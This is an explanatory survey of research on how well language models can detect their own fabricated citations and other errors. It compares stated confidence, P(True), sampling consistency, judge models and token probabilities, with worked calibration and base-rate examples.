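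Neither filter is a good test of a single reference that the user already has, because a model can leave a real paper out of a new list by choosing others. Asking the model repeatedly who wrote that paper avoids this problem.

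## How far can a model's stated confidence be trusted?

Asking a model how sure it is adds one line to the prompt, while checking consistency by sampling requires generating several extra answers. A user can get a confidence figure for a title such as "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" in four ways.

- With the answer: one prompt asks for a reference and a confidence together, and the model writes both in the same reply.
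- Afterwards, in the same conversation: the user asks how likely the paper is to exist while the model's answer still stands in the assistant's turn.
- In a fresh context: a new conversation contains only the claim, or the original question and the claim, and asks for a percentage.
- P(True): the prompt shows the claim and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. A program then reads the probability that the model gives to "(A)", if the developer makes it available.

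A user can ask a model how confident it is before it answers. However, as *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) points out, a figure given in advance is the same for every answer the model might give to that question, so users can't use it to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

*Not One Belief* (2026) compared four common measures of a model's confidence in question-answering conversations and found that they responded to different parts of the same turn. The measures therefore don't all capture the same thing, and a result from one may not hold for another.

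### Calibration and ranking

To measure calibration, researchers sort claims into bins by stated confidence, usually ten bins, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of claims that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each bin:

ECE = Σ (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |share correct − average confidence|.

Suppose a model makes 100 claims and gives each of ten confidence levels to ten of them.

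| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Share correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 10 | 0 | 0% | 20 |
| 30% | 10 | 1 | 10% | 20 |
| 40% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 20 |
| 50% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 20 |
| 60% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 20 |
| 70% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 20 |
| 80% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 20 |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 20 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 points. Only 70% of the claims this model rates at 90% are true, so its figures shouldn't be taken literally, but they rank the claims well. The 36 true and 64 false claims form 2,304 pairs. The true claim has the higher figure in 1,932 of them, counting ties as half, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Subtracting 20 points from every figure, with a floor of zero, would make the calibration perfect and leave the AUROC unchanged.

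By contrast, a model that assigns 90% confidence to every claim and gets 70% of them right has almost the same ECE, 20 points, but an AUROC of only 0.5.

Some studies report a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy before averaging them, giving large gaps more weight. The Brier score, also common, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. It reflects both calibration and how well the stated probabilities rank true claims above false ones.

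### Early experiments

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer elementary maths questions and state its confidence. They chose maths because different questions are hard for GPT-3 than for people, so it couldn't copy the way people express doubt. Its stated confidence was reasonably well calibrated even on question types that differed from the training examples, and didn't just repeat its token probabilities.

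Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested P(True) on models with up to 52 billion parameters. The models answered trivia, arithmetic, programming and other questions, then judged their own answers. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding 20 worked examples made it well calibrated but improved AUROC much less, so the examples mainly taught the models how to use the scale.

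Showing a model several of its own answers made it better at judging whether one of them was correct. In one example, the prompt asked for the third US president and listed five sampled answers: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. It then asked whether "James Monroe" was correct. On all the short-answer tasks, this format did significantly better than showing only the answer being judged, but it helped less with programs and maths solutions. The list shows the model how much its answers vary, so this version of P(True) uses the consistency of its samples.

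Most of these tests used base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, and that training tends to make token probabilities less reliable. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated confidence was typically better calibrated than token probabilities, often with half the expected calibration error (ECE). But Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that models' stated confidence was still too high, and suggested that the models were imitating how people talk about certainty.

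Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured how assistant training affected the calibration of six open models, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities by 13.1 points on average, and the chat format added another 2.7.

In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, stated percentages were usually much less well calibrated than P(True). For the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 51 points for percentages and 23 for P(True). This doesn't necessarily contradict Tian and colleagues, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options for each question, three of which were wrong. A model that gives high confidence to every option does very badly on such a test, and the same problem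 arises when a model checks its own fabricated claim.

### Hard questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found an average stated confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, such as basic science. Psychologists have long seen the same hard-easy effect in people. A simple explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal that changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

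To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, the researchers had models guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age. The models also gave the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers compared these probabilities with US life tables. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%.

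Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models on this task, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.7 points across all the margins, compared with 15.0 for chat models, though the two groups' guesses were about equally good. However, reasoning models could estimate these probabilities from familiar facts about lifespans, and they have no comparable statistics on how reliably they remember obscure papers.

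Humanity's Last Exam is a harsher test. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models to give an answer and a confidence score together. They then replaced the confidence scores with random numbers from 0 to 100 and recalculated the RMS error.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
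| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 points | 45 points |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80 points | 42 points |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 points | 39 points |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 points | 36 points |

By this measure, o3 was far better than o1 but not significantly better than random numbers. Its high-confidence answers were not visibly more accurate than its low-confidence ones. Its error was lower than o1's because its confidence figures were spread more widely, which brought their average closer to its low accuracy.

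On easy maths problems, o3 got 96.7% right, but its stated confidence averaged only 84%. The wording of the prompt also affected its calibration. When Han and colleagues asked it to explain its confidence, its calibration error fell from 24 to 9 points, even though it still didn't give an explanation.

Newer models are more accurate on *Humanity's Last Exam*, but their calibration is still poor. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark, which includes 2026 models, the most accurate model gets 54.8% of the questions right and has a calibration error of 39 points. Errors among the top ten range from 20 to 57 points. When the benchmark came out, typical errors were above 80 points.

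Much of this improvement could come from higher accuracy alone. A model that always states 95% confidence has an error of 85 points if it gets 10% of questions right and 40 points if it gets 55% right, even if it is no better at recognising its mistakes. The benchmark also overstates how overconfident models are in ordinary use, because its organizers kept only questions that the leading models of the time had failed.

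### Confidence in made-up facts

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on factual questions. Each model stated its confidence before answering, and again when a prompt showed it the question with its answer. One set was ordinary trivia. For the other, Marathi speakers used Marathi-language news to write 201 questions about local events, such as which city in western India a politician had visited.

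| Questions and model | AUROC before answering | AUROC after answering | ECE after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, GPT-5.4 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 19.4 points |
| Trivia, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 7.7 points |
| Local news, GPT-5.4 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 28.7 points |
| Local news, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 25.5 points |

Claude's stated confidence on trivia was fairly well calibrated, but when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence only about 70% of the time. Both models did worse on both measures when asked about local news. Language doesn't seem to be the main reason, because translating the trivia into Marathi changed the calibration much less. Kale acknowledges that the two question sets differ in other ways too, but the result is discouraging for obscure references, which, like local news, appear rarely in training data.

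Annotators sorted 200 wrong answers, some of them to maths and logic questions, by type of error. Answers with made-up facts had the highest average confidence, 84% before the model answered and 76% afterwards. The definitions may partly explain this, since annotators counted an answer as hallucinated if the model "confidently" made something up, and as a knowledge gap if it hedged. The averages also don't show how many made-up answers a confidence threshold would catch.

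A model's activations may contain more information about its errors than its stated confidence does. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained probes on the activations of five open models to predict whether an answer was right. On factual questions, the best probes had an AUROC about 0.10 higher than the confidence stated after answering, and an ECE 17 points lower. A chatbot user can't train such probes, because that requires access to the model's activations and a set of questions with known answers.

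### Does longer reasoning help?

Working through a problem can help a model judge whether its answer is right. In Kale's *Beyond Calibration*, Claude's AUROC on maths questions was 0.50 before it answered and 0.79 afterwards. On logic puzzles, however, its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70 and its ECE rose from 34 to 47 points. Kale limited replies to 450 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short, so these figures might not hold for models that reason at length.

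*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes a reason for the harm. As a model reasons, its argument becomes more internally consistent, and it may treat this consistency as a sign that the answer is right. If the model has made up a reference, more reasoning could produce more reasons why the paper sounds plausible without adding any evidence that it exists.

Asking a model for its confidence after it answers may not prompt a new check. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), models form a representation of confidence while writing an answer, before anyone asks for it, and mostly retrieve that representation when asked. It holds information that the token probabilities lack, so the stated confidence has some value, but it isn't an independent check on the answer.

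### Training models to state honest confidence

Developers can train a model to give better figures by choosing a suitable penalty. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability c and the outcome, as in the Brier score. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²,

which is lowest when c = p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, while stating 70% has one of 0.21. A reward for right answers alone gives the model no such reason to state 70%.

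*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that rewards justified confidence and penalizes confident errors after the model has finished reasoning. With this training, the rate of confident errors fell by more than a factor of ten without a loss of accuracy, and the model expressed low confidence in most of its remaining errors. A self-check needs this kind of change because it can separate right answers from wrong ones as well as lower the average confidence.

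Training a model to state its confidence may not carry over to other tasks. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a question alone, whether it would answer correctly. After training on trivia, its AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a passage-completion task. Training on several tasks, including passage completion, raised the AUROC on that task to 0.85. A model trained to state its confidence on trivia could likewise need further training before its stated confidence about references was reliable.

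### Does seeing its own answer make a model more confident?

Few experiments vary whether a model sees its own earlier answer when it states its confidence. The most direct comparison comes from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who used two versions of a prompt. In one, a proposed answer appears in the assistant's turn, and the user then asks how confident the model is. The other is a fresh-context check, in which a single user message contains the question, the same answer and the request for a confidence level.

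The next table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were when the answer was in the assistant's turn. For the verbal scale, models chose one of seven levels, from "very low" to "very high".

| Way of asking | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +15.8 points | +9.8 points | +7.6 points | +7.7 points |
| Percentage | +18.1 points | +17.9 points | +11.2 points | +8.7 points |
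| Verbal scale | +26.8 points | +26.1 points | +22.2 points | +11.3 points |

Sycophancy would have had the opposite effect, making models more confident in the user's answer. The gap also appeared when the questions had no listed options. Open models' stated percentages were then 16.5 points higher on general knowledge and 10.1 higher on maths.

The four options for each question are mutually exclusive, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was 198% to 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's turn, depending on how the model was asked. The fresh context reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

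The better calibration could come from lower confidence in every option rather than better judgement. Only one option in four was right, so a model that lowered its confidence in every option from 60% to 40% would cut its ECE from 35 points to 15 without ranking the options any better. The researchers' plots do show some especially large differences for wrong answers, with confidence near zero when the answer is in the user's turn and up to 60% when it is in the assistant's. Such differences would help a check catch errors, but the researchers don't report AUROC, which would measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

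The wording differed slightly between versions too, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. In the multiple-choice test, the researchers also inserted every option into the assistant's turn, including ones the model would never have chosen.

The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues avoids this last problem, because Gemma saw an answer it had chosen itself. As described earlier, seeing that answer made the model about 21 points too confident. This figure comes from token probabilities rather than stated confidence, and the questions offered only two options. Copying doesn't explain why Gemma kept its visible answers, because on a trivial task it changed 74.5% of the wrong answers that the researchers substituted for its own, compared with 8.8% of its real answers.

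Hiding the answer doesn't protect a model from other hints in the conversation. When a supposed adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence fell 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule implies. For example, if a model is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option, its confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

At Gemma's average ratio, the model's confidence would fall to about 37%, and it would change its answer. Agreement had 1.1 times the effect it should have had. A user who mentions their own doubts when asking how confident the model is may therefore get a much lower figure than those doubts justify.

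*Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models stated maximum confidence more often when a problem was surrounded by unrelated material than when it appeared alone. The researchers didn't test whether the extra confidence was justified, but this seems unlikely because the models' reasoning was also shorter.

For a user who wants a percentage, this evidence favours asking in a new conversation, without putting the old answer in the assistant's turn or hinting at doubt. The figure will probably be lower and closer to the model's real accuracy. It is still unclear whether it also separates real references from invented ones any better. The clearest evidence that a fresh context helps models rate better answers above worse ones comes from their ratings of their own code.

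## How do the methods compare on the same claims?

A fair comparison tests several methods on the same claims. A method that scores 0.79 in one study isn't necessarily better than one that scores 0.70 in another, because the first study may have used easier claims. Invented references are well suited to this kind of test, and Agrawal and colleagues used them in one of the earliest comparisons.

### Direct and indirect questions

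The researchers picked 200 computer-science topics at random and asked each of six models for five existing references per topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They used a web search to determine which titles were real. Four computer scientists labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each one's labels matched the search results on at least 99.

The researchers then asked each model two kinds of question about the titles it had generated. In the direct query, they asked whether the paper exists. One version contained only that question, a second added that a language model had produced the title, and a third also listed other references for comparison. The model answered ten times, and the score was the share of yeses. In the indirect query, they asked in three separate sessions who wrote the paper. The model then compared the author lists in pairs, and the score was their average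 overlap. The direct query is therefore a repeated fresh-context check, while the indirect query measures sampling consistency.

GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and Llama 2 70B 66.2%. For GPT-4, the plain direct query (AUROC 0.887) and the indirect query (0.878) worked about equally well. For ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, the indirect query was the best single method. Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best results for every model. None of the queries worked well for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models, and the results were worst for the smallest, Llama 2 7B.

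The paper also gives the indirect scores for 60 randomly chosen titles from GPT-4 and 60 from ChatGPT, half of them real according to the search. A score of zero means the author lists did not overlap or the model named no authors.

| Model | Invented titles scored zero | Real titles scored zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 26 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| ChatGPT | 23 of 30 | 8 of 30 |

If a user flagged every title with a score of zero, the balanced accuracy on these small samples would be 90% for GPT-4 and 75% for ChatGPT. Most of the difference comes from false alarms. ChatGPT couldn't consistently say who wrote real works such as "Handbook of Imaging Materials", so they scored like invented titles on the indirect query. The labels also contain at least one error. GPT-4's "Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy" was labeled as invented because the search found no result, but the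 researchers later found an exact match by hand.

These models date from 2023, but newer ones still invent references. In the audit reported in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the share of citations without a close match in the databases ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The audit didn't include follow-up questions to the models about their citations, so it doesn't show whether direct and indirect queries work better on newer models.

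### An invented textbook

GPT-4 invented a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making". Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman wrote a real textbook called "Introduction to Operations Research". When Agrawal and colleagues asked who wrote the invented book, GPT-4 named Hillier and Lieberman in all three sessions, so the indirect query did not catch the invention. The semantic entropy of these three answers would be zero.

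The researchers don't report how GPT-4 answered the direct query for this title, and they didn't try the other methods on it. Results from other experiments suggest what would probably happen.

- **Direct question in a new context.** Direct queries tended to miss plausible titles such as surveys and book chapters, and this title is very plausible. GPT-4 might well say that the book exists.
- **Review in the same conversation.** GPT-4 would see the title in its own earlier turn, which tends to make models more confident. If it did reconsider, it could repair the error, because the real title is one it evidently knows.
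- **Stated confidence.** The figure would probably be high, since the title closely resembles a real one and the authors are easy to recall.
- **A second model.** Another model that knows the textbook could make the same association and name the same authors.
- **Asking for the reading list again.** The real title might well come up again, while the invented one might not. This is the most promising of the five, but it would also cast doubt on any real book that GPT-4 happened to leave out.

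A better question might be which books Hillier and Lieberman wrote together. GPT-4 would then have to produce the title without seeing the invented version, as in Chain-of-Verification's open questions. Comparing the two titles would reveal the extra words "and Decision Making". Nobody has tested this on the example. Asking for the publication year wouldn't help, because GPT-4 could give the year of the real book.

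Other titles caused the same problem. For "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", GPT-4 named John W. Tukey, who wrote the classic "Exploratory Data Analysis", in two of three sessions. "Enterprise Modeling: Tackling Business Challenges with the 4EM Approach" got a perfect score because it resembles a real book on the 4EM method. These errors do less harm than a wholly invented paper because a reader who looks up the title will probably find the real book, although that book may not support the claim it is cited for.

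### Comparisons on general questions

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, compared more methods. They took 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks and had GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro answer every question once, then 15 more times. Consistency methods measured how well the answers agreed. For the judge method, either the model that wrote the answer or the other model saw the question and answer in a new context and replied "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure". For Gemini, the researchers also calculated scores from the token probabilities of the first answer. They then combined the methods in a weighted average, using questions with known answers to choose the weights.

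The next table gives the F1 of the best method of each kind on Gemini's answers, with right answers as the positive class.

| Benchmark | Consistency | Token probabilities | Judge | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple word problems (SVAMP) | 89% | 86% | 60% | 88% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 58% | 51% | 34% | 62% |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 81% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Science questions (AI2-ARC) | 95% | 93% | 86% | 95% |
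| Open factual questions (NQ-Open) | 57% | 56% | 48% | 57% |
| Open factual questions (PopQA) | 53% | 46% | 42% | 49% |

The judge did worst on every benchmark. On SVAMP, the best consistency method had an AUROC of 0.88, while Gemini's judgments of its own answers scored 0.51, which is no better than guessing. Gemini got 70% of these problems right, so a check that passed every answer would have an F1 of 82%, compared with the judge's 60%.

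However, the comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage. Its prompt prohibited answering the question again and allowed no reasoning, so it had to assess a calculation without doing it, while the consistency methods could use 15 more attempts at the problem. The gap between the consistency methods and the judge was smaller on the open factual questions, which are closer to references. Bouchard and Chauhan also note that newer models or different prompts might make better judges.

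This may explain why their results differ from those of Agrawal and colleagues, whose direct query worked as well as the indirect one for GPT-4. GPT-4 was a stronger model, answered ten times instead of once, and only had to decide whether a title existed.

Earlier studies rank stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement among samples in different orders. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking can depend on how researchers measure it, even when the answers are the same. A small lead in one comparison is therefore a weak reason to choose a method.

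### Judges with and without the source text

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) gives judges evidence with each claim, so they only have to decide whether the evidence supports it. A judge can do this without knowing anything about the subject, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well a model checks a reference from memory.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) included both situations. A decision model chooses from fixed verdicts and returns a probability for each, without writing an explanation. The researchers compared five of these with GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The judges saw the source text when deciding whether a response was faithful to it, but only the user's request and the response when checking for fabricated facts. All the responses came from other models or from existing documents, so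 the study did not test self-checking.

The results for fabricated facts are still useful because they come from two very different datasets. In FAVABench, people marked errors that ChatGPT and Llama models had made on their own, whereas in HADTest, GPT-4o inserted one error into each false response.

| Judge | Detection rate, natural errors | False alarm rate, natural errors | Detection rate, planted errors | False alarm rate, planted errors |
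|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 59% | 22% | 92% | 7% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 44% | 16% | 92% | 3% |
| TypeSafe's Jev | 75% | 34% | 95% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 48% | 91% | 19% |

GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy was 92.6% on planted errors but only 68.4% on natural ones. Part of this gap may come from the labels, because FAVABench also counts exaggerated and subjective statements as fabrications, and it is hard to say when a statement becomes an exaggeration. Even so, the gap is a further reason not to rely on a test with planted errors.

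Judges with the same balanced accuracy can make opposite mistakes. GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's model both scored 82.7% when they had the source text. GPT-6 Sol missed 6% of the unfaithful responses and wrongly flagged 29% of the faithful ones, while Perplexity's model missed 31% and wrongly flagged 3%.

### When does combining methods help?

Combining two scores helps when each corrects the other's mistakes. Suppose a model invents two titles and also cites two real ones, and the checks return these illustrative scores:

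| Title | Direct score | Indirect score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, sounds like a typical survey | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.45 |
| Invented, resembles a known author's work | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Real, but the model can't recall the authors | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Real and well known | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The direct score has an AUROC of 0.5 on these four titles because it ranks the invented survey above both real works. The indirect score has an AUROC of 0.75 because it ranks one invented title above one real work. The average ranks both real works above both invented titles, so its AUROC is 1.

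Averaging the scores wouldn't help with the invented operations-research textbook if both were high, and it helps little when one method is much weaker than the other. In Bouchard and Chauhan's experiment, the combination had a higher F1 than every individual method only on GSM8K. It was still a reasonable choice, because it was never far behind and a user wouldn't know in advance which individual method would do best.

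Pawar and colleagues give a more detailed comparison, using newer models. Their 13 scores are based on differences in meaning between ten answers, on token probabilities, or on both. None involves asking a model to judge the answer. Their paper does include a "blind judge" prompt, with which GPT-4.1 assesses an answer without a reference, but they used it for labelling and did not compare it with the other methods.

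Three methods combine token probabilities with differences in meaning between sampled answers. A gated method uses semantic entropy when the answers form several clusters and token probabilities when they form only one. A stacked method applies a classifier trained on both kinds of information to every question. CoCoA, a method from earlier research, multiplies the token uncertainty of one answer by its average difference in meaning from the samples. Unlike CoCoA, the gated and stacked methods need labelled answers for training.

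Across 26 combinations of model and dataset, a stacked method had the highest AUROC or tied for it in 11, CoCoA in seven, token probabilities alone in five, and the gated method in three. A score based only on meaning led once. The best stacked version was within 0.05 of the leader in 20 of the 26 cases, so it was a fairly safe choice for anyone with suitable training data. These rankings are uncertain because the leader's confidence interval overlapped at least one other method's on every dataset.

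The following results show how much the benefit of combining methods varied. "Stacked" is the best of the three stacked versions.

| Model and task | Semantic entropy | Token probabilities | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, ambiguous questions | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, questions about a passage | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4, finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
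| GPT-4.1-mini, financial summaries | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

On the finance and law questions, semantic entropy was almost pure noise, so adding it to the token probabilities didn't help. On the ambiguous questions, the trained classifier did worse than either signal alone, perhaps because it had fewer than 200 training examples. The large gain on questions about a passage may not carry over to other tasks, because the most informative feature was answer length. Right answers in that dataset are short extracts, so a long answer is more likely to be wrong whether or not the model is uncertain.

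Both kinds of check miss some errors. Pawar and colleagues looked at wrong answers that had a semantic entropy of zero. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of them also had lower token uncertainty than the median right answer. The model gave these answers consistently and confidently, so combining the two signals can't expose them.

Combining judges has similar limits. Liu and colleagues built a cascade in which the best decision model gives the verdict but passes the items it is least confident about to a second or third model. This raised balanced accuracy on fabricated facts from 82.7% for the best single model to 84.6%. On logical contradictions, the best cascade never passed an item to another model. The judges' mistakes overlapped more there. Of the errors made by Perplexity's model, GPT-6 Sol or both, the two models shared 50% on logical contradictions but only 13% on faithfulness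 to a source.

A cascade also needs a first judge that is less confident when it is wrong. GPT-6 Sol would be a poor first judge because it stated at least 90% confidence for 69% of its errors.

### What do the checks cost?

The methods differ greatly in how many tokens they use. For GPT-4, Agrawal and colleagues used an average of 288 tokens per title for ten answers to the plain direct query, 584 for the indirect query and its comparisons, and 976 for the direct query that lists other references. The plain direct query achieved about the same AUROC as the indirect one with about half the tokens.

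Running all the self-checks on GPT-4's 1,000 titles cost about $74, or roughly seven cents per title. A web search cost 2.5 cents, so looking up a title was cheaper than running every self-check. These are 2023 prices, which have since changed. The researchers called their methods "impractically expensive".

Token probabilities take the least compute to obtain because the model produces them with the original answer. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes a score that uses the average and highest uncertainty among an answer's tokens. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, the score's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that need several answers.

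Many users can't get these probabilities, however. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Claude models have never returned them and Gemini stopped with version 3.1 Pro. Several GPT models return them, but *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not. For GPT-5.4, Pawar and colleagues could get the probability of the chosen token but not of the alternatives.

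References can also be checked with little compute and without questioning a model. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes a classifier that uses only the text of a citation, including features such as the number of authors, the year and the length of the journal's name. Its AUROC was 0.876, and 0.834 on citations from models left out of its training. These figures are close to those for GPT-4's direct and indirect queries, though the references and labels were different. The classifier may partly have learned the labelling rule, since a citation with missing authors is also harder to match to a database record. Still, its results suggest that a self-check on full citations should have to beat a simple classifier as well as random guessing.

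The next table compares the methods as researchers usually run them. It counts calls made after the original answer.

| Method | Extra calls per claim | Needs token probabilities? | Typical blind spot | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review in the same conversation | 1, with the whole conversation as input | No | An error the model stands by | A right answer the model drops under pressure |
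| Direct question in a new context | 1 to 10 | No | A plausible title, such as a survey | A real paper the model never learned about |
| Indirect question in new contexts | 3, plus comparisons | No | A title close to a famous work | A real paper whose authors the model can't recall |
| Semantic entropy | About 10, plus comparisons | Optional | The same wrong answer every time | A question with several right answers |
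| Stated confidence | 0 or 1 | No | A made-up detail with a high figure | A right answer with a low figure |
| P(True) | 1 | Yes | A false claim that looks familiar | A true claim that looks unfamiliar |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0 | Yes | An error the model makes confidently | A long right answer, if the score adds up uncertainty over tokens |

None of these comparisons tests all four methods (same-conversation review, a fresh-context check, sampling consistency and stated confidence) on the same claims with equal compute. Bouchard and Chauhan come closest, but they left out same-conversation review and compared one-word verdicts with 15 extra answers. Polat and colleagues compared self-critique with independent verification questions on the same chemical claims, but they scored the revised answers, so their results don't separate detecting an error from repairing it.

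A fair test would use both invented and real references cited by the same model, and give every method the same number of tokens per reference. With about 600 tokens, researchers could run one indirect query, ask the direct question 20 times, or let the model reason at length before giving a single verdict. A review in the original conversation would have to fit the earlier messages into the same budget, leaving less room to reason as the conversation grew. Researchers could then set each method's threshold to give the same false alarm rate and compare how many invented references each one caught.

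## When does a self-check beat chance?

"Chance" can mean either of two baselines. One is a coin toss for each claim, which has a balanced accuracy of 50%. The other always gives the more common verdict, so if 95% of a model's claims are true, it accepts them all and is right 95% of the time. A self-check can have a balanced accuracy well above 50% and still be right less often than accepting every claim.

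Take a check that flags 70% of fabrications and 10% of true claims, and apply it to two sets of 1,000 claims:

| | 20% fabricated | 5% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications flagged | 140 of 200 | 35 of 50 |
| True claims flagged | 80 of 800 | 95 of 950 |
| Precision | 64% | 27% |
| Accuracy of the check | 86% | 89% |
| Accuracy of accepting everything | 80% | 95% |
| Fabricated share of passed claims | 7.7% | 1.7% |

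The check has a balanced accuracy of 80% in both sets, but it beats accepting everything only in the first. Each correct flag adds one right verdict compared with accepting everything, and each false alarm removes one, so more than half the flags have to be correct. This happens when

fabricated claims ÷ true claims > false alarm rate ÷ detection rate.

The right-hand side is 1/7 for this check, so the check is more accurate than accepting every claim only if more than one claim in eight is fabricated. If more than three quarters of the claims are fabricated, flagging all of them is more accurate than using the check.

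Davidson and colleagues compare a model with the second guesser by subtracting the share of the more common kind of claim from the model's accuracy. Only a model that beats this guesser gets a positive score. The check in the table would score +6 points on the first set and −6 on the second.

### What a flag is worth

The check is still useful on the second set. Someone with time to look up 130 of the 1,000 claims would find six or seven fabrications by choosing at random, but 35 by choosing the flagged claims. Accepting every claim is more accurate but doesn't help someone decide which ones to look up.

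A flag multiplies the odds that a claim is fabricated by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, which is 7 here. Odds of 1 to 19 (5%) become 7 to 19 (27%). Flagging claims by coin toss would leave the odds unchanged. The medical-image models in VeriMap accepted 71% of their wrong answers and 81% of their right ones, so a rejection multiplied the odds of an error by only about 1.5 (29% divided by 19%).

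Accuracy also gives equal weight to misses and false alarms, which are rarely equally bad. On the second set, the check catches 35 fabrications and raises 95 false alarms, so it is better than accepting everything if a miss is more than 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. It passes 15 fabrications and 855 true claims, so flagging everything is better still if a miss is more than 57 times as bad.

If the check returns a calibrated probability p that a claim is fabricated, the user should flag the claim when

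p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. An author who can look up a reference in seconds should choose a low threshold. A conference that might reject a paper over a reference has reason to choose a higher one, or to have a person check every flag.

### How common are fabrications?

The share of fabricated references varies with the model that wrote them and their stated publication year. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references on 40 computer-science topics and searched for the titles. The share without a close match ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek's model to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. It also rose with the stated publication year, from 27.6% for references dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025.

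If the check from the table had the same detection and false alarm rates on all these references, it would be right 87% of the time on DeepSeek's, slightly better than the 86% from accepting everything. It would be right 71% of the time on Hunyuan's, much worse than the 95% from rejecting everything.

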